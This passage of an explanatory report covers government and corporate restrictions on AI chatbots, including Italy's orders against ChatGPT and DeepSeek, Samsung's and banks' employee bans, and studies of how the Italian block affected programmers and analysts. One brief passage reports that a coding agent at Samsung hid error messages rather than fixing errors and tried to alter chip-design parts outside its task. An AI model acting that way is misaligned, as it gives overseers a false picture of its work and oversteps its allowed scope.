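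The Garante had reserved the right to act again if OpenAI fell short on the first seven conditions, but once millions of Italians had the service back, taking it away over a publicity campaign would have been awkward. An authority should probably ask for anything difficult before it lifts a restriction.

### What the lifting left open

The hardest question in the case was whether OpenAI had been entitled to train its models on people's data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent or a contract with the person. Another basis, legitimate interest, allows processing without consent if the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. This basis suits AI developers because asking everyone on the internet for permission is impractical.

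The condition on legal basis applied only to data from ChatGPT's own users. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data in its first phase of training came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl. It also said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed that information to learn how language works. People who had never used ChatGPT could now object to OpenAI training on their data, but mostly after it had already done so. The law firm Lewis Silkin pointed out in 2023 that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had collected its historical training data lawfully, or would delete it on request.

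In January 2024 the Garante argued that OpenAI should have settled on a legal basis before it began collecting data, and could not show that it had. The company's impact assessment dated from February 2023, three months after launch, and its assessment of legitimate interest was undated. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a mass-market product. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only when Europeans started using the service, and said its lawyers had started on the paperwork on 11 January 2023.

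No court has decided who was right. If the Garante had kept ChatGPT blocked until somebody settled the legal basis for past training, the block could have lasted for years. It ended within a month because the Garante asked for changes OpenAI could make on its website and left the rest to an investigation that continued while the service was available. Any government that restricts a frontier model over a danger nobody yet knows how to remove will likewise have to choose between keeping the restriction until there is a solution and lifting it in exchange for what the developer can do now.

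### The fine and the one-stop shop

On 2 November 2024, in a decision announced on 20 December, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It based the fine on the unreported breach, the missing legal basis, the poor privacy notice, the lack of age checks and the failed campaign of 2023. OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI put up a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the entire decision. Judge Damiana Colla relied only on the first ground, finding that the Garante had not been the right authority to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

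Under the GDPR, each country's authority can act on processing that affects its residents, so a company that operates across Europe could face some thirty regulators over a single product. The one-stop-shop rule avoids this by giving the lead to the authority in the country where the company has its main or only European establishment. That authority adopts the decision in cooperation with the others, which can object to its draft. Several did so in a case about WhatsApp, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, required Ireland's authority to impose a much higher fine than it had planned, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

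A company with no establishment in Europe has no lead data-protection authority, so any national authority there can pursue it. OpenAI was in this position when Stanzione signed his order. It had incorporated an Irish subsidiary six days earlier, but the Irish authority did not recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings 20 days before that recognition, and it took another eight months to reach a decision.

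The Board had advised in 2019 that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The Garante took this to cover only continuing infringements, so it sent those to Ireland and kept the ones it considered finished. Colla disagreed. The Board had written that the problem arose "mainly" with continuing infringements, and she held that this did not exclude finished ones. She also held that a court should not have to examine the merits of a case to find out who may decide it. She noted that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

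Lawyers disagree about whether the case can continue. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take it over, and writes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the file "merely changes hands". *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, in which case nobody can punish it. The second view is more worrying because any foreign developer could escape punishment by setting up in Ireland after the conduct ended. In a notice on its website, the Italian authority, Garante Privacy, describes its removal of the annulled decision as temporary, so it may not regard the matter as closed.

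Three years after the block, OpenAI had paid no fine, and most of what the Garante had achieved in the case dated from April 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block and the other European investigations with the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age checks, and says that none of these would have happened voluntarily. This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI had begun its legal paperwork in January 2023 and revised its privacy policy two weeks before the block. But OpenAI had shown no sign of building a form for people who had never used ChatGPT, and the block certainly made it act faster.

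The one-stop shop would also make a second Italian block harder to sustain. OpenAI now has a lead authority in Ireland, so the Garante could act alone only in exceptional cases, chiefly under Article 66 of the GDPR, which permits urgent provisional measures for up to three months. That limit is a sunset clause, and OpenAI could wait for the block to expire. To keep ChatGPT blocked for longer, the Garante would have to persuade the Irish authority or the European Data Protection Board.

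### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model it said matched OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

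The Garante blocked DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, for reasons given in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025). The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer a service to people in the EU, and Italians with an account could still use DeepSeek's website that day. The company had no representative in the EU, its privacy policy was available only in English, and it stored data in China without the safeguards that the law requires. The block was "definitive", whereas ChatGPT's had been "provisional", and the order listed no steps that would end it. However, the Garante kept its investigation open, so the block may be less final than "definitive" suggests.

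*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the order against DeepSeek was still in force a year later, and Cross-Border Data Forum described it as continuing on 19 March 2026. It is therefore an ongoing case that has lasted at least 413 days, about 14 times as long as the block on ChatGPT.

It is harder to say how much the order achieves. It threatens DeepSeek with fines and a criminal penalty, but a company with no office in Europe has little to fear from either, and DeepSeek had pulled its app before the order arrived. The order covers what two Chinese companies do with Italians' data. It does not stop anyone from downloading one of DeepSeek's open models and running it on a computer other than DeepSeek's. In June 2025, a German authority instead asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Christakis and Raj find that DeepSeek's market share has stayed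 low in the West, and they give regulators some of the credit. Worldwide, however, downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 came out, and losing Italy did not hurt DeepSeek enough to change its position.

DeepSeek responded differently in South Korea. In mid-February 2025 the country's privacy authority announced a suspension of new downloads of the app, after DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken some of the country's rules into account. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the app returned at the end of April, so the suspension lasted about ten weeks. It was milder than Italy's measure because it applied only to new downloads.

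This pair of cases is better evidence about cooperation than a comparison between DeepSeek and OpenAI, because both cases involved the same company and product at about the same time. DeepSeek cooperated in one country and denied that the law applied to it in the other, and only the case in which it cooperated ended. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to the Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement, formal accountability structures and DeepSeek's commercial interest in each market. If they are right, DeepSeek's cooperation itself depended on how much it stood to lose.

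DeepSeek later made some concessions in Europe. It named an EU representative in late May 2025, which fixed one of the faults the Garante had listed. It also gave binding commitments to Italy's antitrust authority, which had investigated whether the company warned users that its chatbot might produce false information. That authority closed its case, but the Garante's order stayed in force. Partial cooperation, or cooperation with a different regulator, was evidently not enough to get the order lifted.

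Many governments have also banned DeepSeek from official devices. Australia and Taiwan did so in February 2025, and the Czech Republic followed in July. Their concern was national security, especially the risk of data ending up in China, which a better privacy notice would not address. None of these three bans had ended, according to a list of measures that Insurance Journal published in January 2026. The bans apply to users and set no conditions for DeepSeek to meet, so the company can do little to end them.

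### Replika and Grok

Before it blocked ChatGPT, the Garante had used its emergency power on another chatbot, Replika, an artificial companion made by the American company Luka. It blocked Replika on 2 February 2023 because the app had no working age check and posed risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In June 2023 it agreed to suspend the block if Luka met a set of conditions. As with OpenAI, it fined the company after relaxing the restriction, in this case 5 million euros in 2025.

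Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Communications regulators imposed these blocks, not privacy authorities, but as with Italy's block on ChatGPT, they lifted them after the company responded. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X, the social network that carries Grok, added safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after X wrote to describe the steps it was taking. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if it found more violations.

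Italy chose not to block Grok over the same problem. The Garante instead formally warned people who use Grok, ChatGPT and a tool called Clothoff to make such images, and reminded the providers to design their products properly (Garante Privacy, 2026). It also left Character.AI, another companion chatbot, online while it investigated. In July 2026 it fined the chatbot's maker 158,000 euros for failings that included weak protection of minors, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. The Garante had blocked Replika in 2023 partly for the same failing.

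| Order | What the company did | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Accepted conditions | About 20 weeks until the conditional suspension |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Offered measures within about a week | 29 days |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Denied that EU law applied | At least 413 days, unended |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Admitted faults and corrected them | About 10 weeks |
| Grok, Malaysia | Added safeguards | 12 days |
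| Grok, Indonesia | Promised safeguards in writing | 22 days |

### How well the lever works

Orders against chatbots have usually ended when the maker cooperated. Five of the six cases fit this pattern, and in the exception the company rejected the regulator's authority. Six famous cases cannot prove a rule, but they support the explanation that restrictions end when their conditions are met far better than the school bans did. None of these endings needs an election or change of leadership to explain it.

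"Cooperate" is a broad term, though. OpenAI helped shape its own conditions, and the Garante let it use a weaker age gate than the one ordered. Indonesia lifted its block on the basis of a letter. Regulators were also under pressure, because a block deprived their own citizens of a popular product, and a reasonable offer from the company let them lift it without losing face. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a regulator got what it wanted or settled for less.

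Gualdi and Cordella (2024) are more critical of the Italian case in *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*. They argue that the Garante failed to recognise what is distinctive about generative AI, and that rigid rules for such a fluid technology will probably achieve less than regulators intend.

The condition on false information is the best example in their favour. The right to correct personal data makes sense for a database, where a clerk can find the wrong entry and change it. A language model has no entry for each person. It generates statements about people from patterns learned across a huge amount of text, so there may be no single place to make a correction. OpenAI told the Garante that it fixed inaccuracies through further training where it could, and otherwise stopped the model from giving out information about the person. Blocking those answers helps someone whom ChatGPT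 has falsely described, but it neither makes the correction the Garante wanted nor erases the information from the model.

Most of the other conditions required no special understanding of the technology. A privacy notice, an opt-out and an age gate are as feasible for a chatbot as for a shopping site, and OpenAI supplied them. The Garante had also foreseen that correction might be impossible and provided for erasure instead, so it was not entirely naive. Gualdi and Cordella are right about the demands that concerned the model itself, which OpenAI did not fully meet, so the order changed the company's website much more than the model.

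This is discouraging for limits on frontier AI, where the feared harm usually comes from what a model can do. If a government asked a developer to show that a model would never help anyone build a weapon, the developer might be unable to do so honestly, and both sides would be tempted to accept a substitute for that proof.

Ireland's authority has had some success restricting training. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It resumed nearly a year later, in May 2025, with better notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both restrictions outlasted every block in the table that has ended. One reason may be that neither took away anything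 people were already using.

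## Companies that barred employees from AI tools

Samsung's ban lasted about three years, even though some of its engineers had been using ChatGPT for less than two months when it began. The company's chip division had allowed ChatGPT at work in March 2023. According to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023), one employee then uploaded confidential source code while trying to fix a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting so that ChatGPT could write the minutes.

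Samsung responded to the leaks partly by limiting how much employees could enter into ChatGPT, Farooqui (2025) reported. On 1 May 2023 it announced a ban that covered company computers, tablets and phones and its internal networks. Employees could still use ChatGPT on their own devices as long as they entered nothing about the company. Taipei Times reported that 65% of respondents to a staff survey in April had said such services posed a security risk, so many employees may have thought the ban reasonable.

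Samsung called the restriction temporary and promised its own tools for translating, summarising and writing software. In June 2023 Kyung Kye-hyun, the president of the chip division, told an audience at Yonsei University that ChatGPT could write and check code in 10 minutes when an engineer with six years' experience needed 60, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Introduce Customized AI Replacing ChatGPT Within This Year*. Kyung could see these benefits within six weeks of the ban, even though the leaks had happened in his own division. Ignorance of what ChatGPT could do therefore doesn't explain why the ban lasted another three years.

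### The in-house substitute

Kyung wanted his division to have its own model, at least as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, by the end of 2023. Samsung released a model called Gauss that November. A year later, about 60% of the software developers in the device division, which makes phones and home appliances, were using a Gauss coding assistant, according to Samsung (2024). Office staff had a chat service that could summarise documents, translate and draft emails. The chip division had a separate assistant.

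The 60% figure is weak evidence of the assistant's quality, because the developers weren't supposed to use the outside alternatives. Samsung claimed that the larger versions of its second model, Gauss2, matched or beat the leading open-source models, but that comparison didn't include ChatGPT. In October 2024 an umbrella group of Samsung unions wrote to the executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, asking for "the world's best tools". The unions argued that ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for companies, would address the security risks, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics unveils generative AI Gauss2 to assist employees* (2024).

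Having Gauss probably made Samsung's ban last longer. Employees with no AI would have complained sooner, and managers could tell themselves they were only giving up other companies' AI. But Samsung then had to keep pace with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which it could not do indefinitely. A pause on frontier AI might also be easier to accept if people kept useful older or narrower models, though each year those would look worse next to any models a country outside the pause was building.

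### How Samsung's ban ended

Samsung loosened the ban in stages. By May 2025, Samsung Electronics and two affiliates, Samsung Display and the battery maker Samsung SDI, had widened access to ChatGPT under new security rules. Farooqui reported that the users were mainly in departments working with AI technologies, and less often in product development. In April and May 2026, the company tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House*. The device division opened all three to its staff on 12 June, 1,138 days after the memo.

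Counting the 2025 easing as a substantial loosening would put the ban's length at two years. The later date seems better because that was when a whole division first got access. But the two dates are more than a year apart, even in such a well-known case, so these durations are rough.

Reports differ on when Samsung's chip division allowed AI tools. Nam reported on 11 June that the division had no schedule yet, whereas TechBriefly (2026) wrote that it already used Claude and had opened access to ChatGPT on 12 June. Engineers at System LSI, Samsung's chip-design unit, had been using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code since May, according to InternetUA (2026), which cites the Korean outlet Chosun Biz. Any remaining wait was short, because on 21 June OpenAI announced that every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, and all device staff worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding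 tool Codex. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) calls this one of its largest deployments to companies.

Samsung now uses outside AI in some of the work it had most wanted to protect. At System LSI, Claude Code helped finish one task in about two days that could have taken more than a month. Claude Code has also hidden error messages instead of fixing the errors, and tried to change parts of a chip design that it should have left alone, so engineers check everything it produces. The 2023 ban was about leaks, not mistakes like these.

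### The banks

Several Wall Street banks restricted ChatGPT before Samsung did. Retail Banker International reported that JPMorgan Chase did so in February 2023 as part of its controls on outside software, and that no incident prompted the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Bank of America added ChatGPT to a routine reminder about unauthorised apps such as WhatsApp. It also listed Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo among the banks with restrictions.

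These banks treated ChatGPT much like any other unapproved program. Under such a rule, whoever wants the software has to make the case for it, which may be one reason the banks' restrictions lasted so much longer than New York's first school block. The rule also gave employees an obvious way to get AI, by persuading the bank to approve some version of it.

JPMorgan approved an AI tool that it had built itself, LLM Suite, which it released in summer 2024. The platform gives employees access to language models in what the bank calls a secure environment. OODA Loop pointed out that it uses technology from OpenAI, whose chatbot the bank had restricted about 18 months earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that about 50,000 of the bank's 240,000 employees had access by July 2024. The platform had 200,000 users within eight months of its release, partly because of employee demand, according to JPMorganChase's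 *LLM Suite named 2025 "Innovation of the Year" by American Banker* (2025).

JPMorgan kept its ban on using outside chatbots for work when it introduced its own, LLM Suite, according to FStech's *JPMorgan launches in-house AI chatbot as research analyst*. This was a reversal through narrower rules, since staff could now use the in-house chatbot, but anyone who asked only whether JPMorgan still banned ChatGPT would have recorded the restriction as still in force.

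Citigroup began with two tools in December 2024, one for searching its internal policies and one for summarising and comparing documents. About 140,000 employees in eight countries could use them (Bautzer, *Citigroup rolls out artificial intelligence tools for employees in eight countries*). Citi (2025) announced that the tools had reached 76 countries by September 2025. CIO Dive reported that the document tool later grew into a workspace that runs on Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models.

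Goldman Sachs opened its GS AI Assistant to the whole firm in June 2025. The assistant gives employees access to several models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, behind the company's firewall, as Morris (2025) reported in *Goldman Sachs rolls out an internal AI assistant firm-wide*. In April 2025, American Banker described Bank of America as mostly silent about generative AI while its rivals were setting up portals. By November, more than 130,000 Bank of America employees had permission to use AI productivity tools, and the bank expected everyone to have them by the end of the year, according to Kell (2025).

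| Company | Restriction began | Wide access | Approximate gap | What employees got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | February 2023 | Summer 2024 | 18 months | An in-house platform using OpenAI's technology |
| Citigroup | February 2023 | December 2024 | 22 months | In-house tools, later running on Gemini and Claude |
| Goldman Sachs | February 2023 | June 2025 | 28 months | Several outside models behind the firm's firewall |
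| Bank of America | February 2023 | By November 2025 | At most 33 months | AI productivity tools for companies |
| Samsung's device division | May 2023 | June 2026 | 37 months | ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude |

The gaps in the table end at the date of wide access, but some employees had access earlier. Goldman had reportedly tested its assistant for over a year with more than 10,000 people, nearly a quarter of its workforce. On the other hand, the table includes only companies that publicly opened access, so it may understate how long corporate bans last. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple restricted ChatGPT and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, in May 2023, also for fear of leaks. The restrictions at Apple, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo have no comparably clear end dates.

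### What the enterprise terms changed

In early 2023, an employer could not delete what its staff had pasted into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could use the text to train later models. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so a competitor might in principle have extracted a company's code with the right prompt. Farooqui states that Samsung's code did become part of ChatGPT's training data, but this looks like an inference from OpenAI's general policy. The employer would also have struggled to find out what had leaked, because it could not see what staff typed into their personal accounts.

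A contract can bar the developer from training on what employees enter. OpenAI announced in April 2023 that it would exclude business subscribers' conversations from training by default. Private hosting goes further, because the company or a contractor it trusts runs the model in a closed environment, so the text need not reach the developer's public service. Company accounts let an employer choose who may use which tool, and an employer that also logs what people enter can trace a leak to the person responsible.

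These measures don't stop an employee from pasting in a secret, but they limit who receives it. A company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise still sends its data outside and relies on OpenAI to keep its promises, while a bank that keeps the models behind its own firewall has to trust the supplier with less.

All five companies in the table opened access through arrangements of this kind, and none of them just let staff use the public chatbot. This is good evidence that the companies needed better terms before they would reverse their bans, but it doesn't show that better terms were enough. OpenAI made its promise about business customers a week before Samsung's ban, and the unions recommended ChatGPT Enterprise about 20 months before the device division adopted it.

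Competition helps to explain the timing. *Samsung launches sweeping AI transformation under Lee Jae-yong* (Kim, 2026) reports that Samsung acted in 2026 because it feared falling behind. Lee had called for AI in every part of the business in his New Year's address. Samsung's rival SK Hynix, which had relied on an in-house service, was considering ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot in June 2026. *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (Song, 2026) reports a view in the industry that not using AI had become riskier than using it. The tools were also harder to do without, because they had improved from chatbots that suggested a few lines of code in 2023 to ones that could shorten a month's work to two days.

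Pressure from employees mattered too. According to *Banks must loosen up on ChatGPT use*, senior risk managers came to think that restricting access was untenable, because it encouraged employees to use the tools without approval and put off new recruits. A change of leadership explains little of Samsung's reversal, since Lee was already executive chairman when the unions wrote to him in 2024, and he called for outside AI in 2026.

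Samsung also had business reasons to favour OpenAI. *Samsung opens ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex access after AI restrictions* (AI News, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to supply memory chips for OpenAI's data centres, and that its affiliate Samsung SDS had signed up to resell ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea. These deals don't prove that Samsung lowered its standards, but they meant that by 2026 it could earn money by deciding that it had met its own condition for lifting the ban. Unlike in Italy, where the data-protection authority checked whether OpenAI had met its conditions, no outside authority checked Samsung's decision.

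### What companies still forbid

The corporate restrictions that remained in 2026 were mostly narrower. JPMorgan blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude in June, two months after Goldman Sachs made a similar move (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*). Both banks had spent the previous two years giving AI to their employees, so a general fear of chatbots is unlikely to be the reason. The blocks may have more to do with the supplier's rules about where people can use Claude, or with tensions between the United States and China, and better data protection would do little about either.

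Chipmakers have their own reasons to keep AI tools out of some work. Song mentions several cases of former Samsung and SK Hynix employees taking technology to Chinese companies, and quotes Choi Byung-ho, a Korea University professor, who expects companies to start with AI in areas unrelated to security. OpenAI's agreement with Samsung is consistent with this caution in one respect, since it covers device staff worldwide but chip staff only in Korea.

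In a Cisco survey that OODA Loop cited in September 2024, 27% of organisations said they had banned public generative AI applications at least temporarily. That figure includes organisations that had already lifted their bans, so the share with a ban in force may have been lower. It also covers only bans on public applications, so a company like JPMorgan could be counted in the 27% while tens of thousands of its employees used a private chatbot every day.

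More recent surveys tend to measure AI use rather than bans. In one by the French public investment bank Bpifrance, which AI News reported in June 2026, 77% of 534 heads of mid-sized companies said their firms used generative AI. At most 23% of the surveyed firms could have had a complete ban, and the true share was probably far smaller, because some companies that don't use AI have never banned it. The share that still bars public chatbots could be higher than 23%, since a company can ban them while providing an approved tool. There seems to be no recent figure comparable to Cisco's.

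### Why schools could not buy the same solution

Samsung objected to ChatGPT because of where the data went, and a supplier could change that without making the chatbot less useful. Schools objected mainly to what students did with the answers, which is harder for a supplier to fix. A student who has ChatGPT Enterprise write an essay learns no more than one who uses the free version, and a chatbot that withholds the answer, as Google promised its own would, is less attractive to a student who wants to finish homework quickly.

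Companies also had an easier decision than school systems. Samsung would suffer from a leak and profit from faster work, so it could weigh the two and decide internally. In a school system, teachers may save time while students lose practice. Employees pressed Samsung and JPMorgan for more AI, while parents pressed New York for less.

The developers had a strong commercial reason to solve the companies' problem, because a large employer that lifts its ban can bring in many thousands of paying users at once. They would have the same incentive if a government limited deployment of a frontier model. If the government were worried about confidential data, the developers could probably satisfy it within a year or two. If it were worried that the model could help someone build a weapon, better contract terms would help less, because the model is just as capable behind a bank's firewall. Approved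 accounts and logs would still make it easier to exclude or catch a malicious user, so the government might fairly quickly allow trusted customers to use the model. Developers could not get a pause on training lifted this way, because no contract with a customer makes it safer to train the next model.

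## Measurements and surveys of behaviour under the bans

There is little record of how people behaved under most AI bans. Banks do not publish how much their staff wrote before and after losing ChatGPT, and New York's schools had little data on AI use. The main exception is Italy's block on ChatGPT, which began almost without warning on 31 March 2023. It covered the whole country, while people doing the same jobs across the border kept their access. Economists treated it as a natural experiment, an event that happens to divide people into groups, much as a researcher would in a trial.

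The best-known statistic about any AI ban is that Italy's ban halved the output of programmers there. Two economists produced that figure and have since replaced it with an estimated effect close to zero.

### How the comparison works

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian programmers finish 100 tasks in the week before the block and 92 in the week after, while French programmers go from 100 to 97. Italian output fell by 8 tasks, but French output fell by 3 without any block, perhaps because Easter was coming. The estimated effect of the block is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 5 tasks.

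With thousands of people and many days, researchers estimate the same thing with an equation:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is what person i produced on day t. αᵢ is that person's usual level, which accounts for lasting differences such as skill, and λₜ is whatever affected everyone on that day. Dᵢₜ equals 1 for Italians once the block has begun and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the block. εᵢₜ is the part of the outcome that the other terms don't explain.

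These comparisons are valid only if, without the block, Italians' behaviour would have changed in the same way as their neighbours'. Researchers can't observe this, so they can only check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. That check is less reassuring than usual because Good Friday fell a week after the block began. If Italians wind down for the holiday differently from the French, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of losing ChatGPT.

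### Where the 50% figure came from

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. The sample included 1,786 users in Italy, with the rest in Austria and France. GitHub automatically records the time of each action, and anyone can see the activity on public projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user published a release (a packaged version of a program for others to download) on a given day.

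On an average day, only 2.4% of the users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile published a release. On the first two working days of the block, the Italian figure fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group. That drop is half of the 2.4% average, which is where the "around 50%" comes from.

About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the widely quoted figure amounts to roughly 12 fewer people publishing a release on each of two days. Numbers this small make the estimate very uncertain. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% range from a fall of about 9% to a fall of about 91%.

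The effect on releases was also the only significant result in eight tests. Three broader measures of GitHub activity showed no significant change, and neither did any of the four measures among users who listed no organisation. If the block had done nothing and the tests were independent, there would still have been about a one in three chance of at least one significant result. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three working days.

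The finding still has some value. People who listed an employer were probably more likely to be coding for work, so an effect confined to them is plausible. But "output" in the headline meant releases, and a programmer can do a full day's work without publishing a release.

### The paper that replaced it

Kreitmeir and Raschky state that *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) supersedes their earlier paper. They expanded the sample to 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared four working days before the block with four after it. The main outcome was now whether a user did anything productive on a given day, such as submitting code, closing a reported problem or publishing a release, whereas they had relied on releases alone in the earlier paper.

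On an average day, 23.1% of users did. The estimated effect of the block was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is precise enough that a fall of more than about 4% is unlikely.

The average covers two groups of users who responded differently. Among users who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, whom the paper treats as less experienced, the chance of productive activity rose by about 10% for two working days, then the increase shrank. The more experienced users' overall output did not change significantly, though they closed somewhat fewer reported problems, which is fairly routine work.

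Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that losing ChatGPT helped beginners because the early 2023 version often produced faulty code, and beginners took longer to notice and fix the faults. They concede that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Account age is also a crude measure of experience, since someone who has programmed for 20 years may have joined GitHub recently.

The less experienced users also had more of their proposed changes accepted, an increase of 1.2 points on a base of 2.6, or about 46%. The original headline used the same arithmetic, which here would suggest that banning ChatGPT improved the quality of beginners' work by nearly half. Four days of data are too little to support that conclusion, and the 50% fall calls for the same caution.

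The newer estimates are also weak in one respect, because they allow Italian activity to have followed a different trend from activity elsewhere, and eight days of data is little to estimate that from. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their results as stable without these trends, but removing them turns the overall change in output into a significant rise of about 5%. Still, no version of the 2024 analysis shows a large fall in overall output. The earlier 50% figure concerned releases over two days, and the same economists later found no overall loss.

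### A longer study with a different answer

A piece of software work can take weeks, so two or four days is a short time to study. In *Beyond Code*, Fatooreh Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. They matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries and counted the projects they started, the code changes they made and the changes they proposed to other people's projects.

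By this measure, productivity fell by 6.4% during the block and returned to normal afterwards. The loss was concentrated among novices, defined as the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Their productivity fell by 15.2%, while that of more experienced users did not change significantly. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although that result is only weakly significant.

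In the paper's abstract, Fatooreh Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code. This is harder to accept, because knowledge sharing did not fall significantly when Italians lost ChatGPT. It rose above its earlier level after they got ChatGPT back, mostly in the third week. The researchers suggest that regaining the tool freed up time, but Italians had the same tool in February and March and shared less.

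| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Fatooreh Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time under the block | First two working days | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Outcome | Chance of publishing a release that day | Chance of any productive action that day | Number of contributions per week |
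| Overall effect | About −50%, only for users with a listed organisation | No significant change | −6.4% |
| Less experienced users | No significant change | About +10% for two days | −15.2% |

The two later studies disagree about beginners, and the difference in study length explains only part of this. In *Beyond Code*, Italian productivity was already 7.9% lower in the first week of the block, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether people worked, while *Beyond Code* measured how much they did, but this explains little because Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted actions and again found no overall fall. The studies also define beginners differently, use different comparison countries and handle trends differently, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

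For programmers as a whole, then, the short-run cost was somewhere between nothing and about 6%. Whether beginners gained or lost is unsettled.

Italians could use GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, throughout the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were also available, but according to Fatooreh Bonabi and colleagues, Bard did not reach the European Union until July 2023, and Claude did not arrive until 2024. If the later dates are right, Italians who gave up on ChatGPT had few good alternatives, which makes the modest losses more striking.

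### Financial analysts and share prices

The block seems to have affected financial analysts, who forecast companies' profits, more clearly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined 177 analysts who covered 112 Italian companies. About a third probably worked in Italy, judging by the country codes of their office telephone numbers. The paper compared Italian and foreign analysts of the same company in the same month, which is useful because any news about the company reaches both groups.

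During the block, the Italian group became 10.9% less likely to issue any forecast for a company in a given month. It also issued 0.29 fewer forecasts per company per month, or 0.14 fewer per analyst. Both falls in the number of forecasts were modest, and the fall per analyst was about a tenth of a standard deviation.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the final version of this research, measures whether people stopped using AI, which the GitHub studies do not. The researchers ran software that detects AI-written text on analysts' reports and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the block. The number of forecasts fell most among analysts whose earlier reports had looked most like AI-assisted work, and the forecasts became less accurate.

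AI detectors are unreliable on a single student's essay, but they are better suited to measuring how AI use changes from month to month. If the software wrongly flags the same share of human writing in April as in March, the errors largely cancel when researchers compare the two months.

Several large banks had restricted ChatGPT before Italy acted, so some of these analysts may have been breaking their employers' rules. The traces of AI in analysts' reports could come from people who ignored such rules or from firms that had none, and the published results do not separate the two.

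Bertomeu and colleagues also compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of 228 similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The Italian companies most exposed to generative AI, those in information and professional services, lost 8.7% relative to their counterparts over the four weeks. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly.

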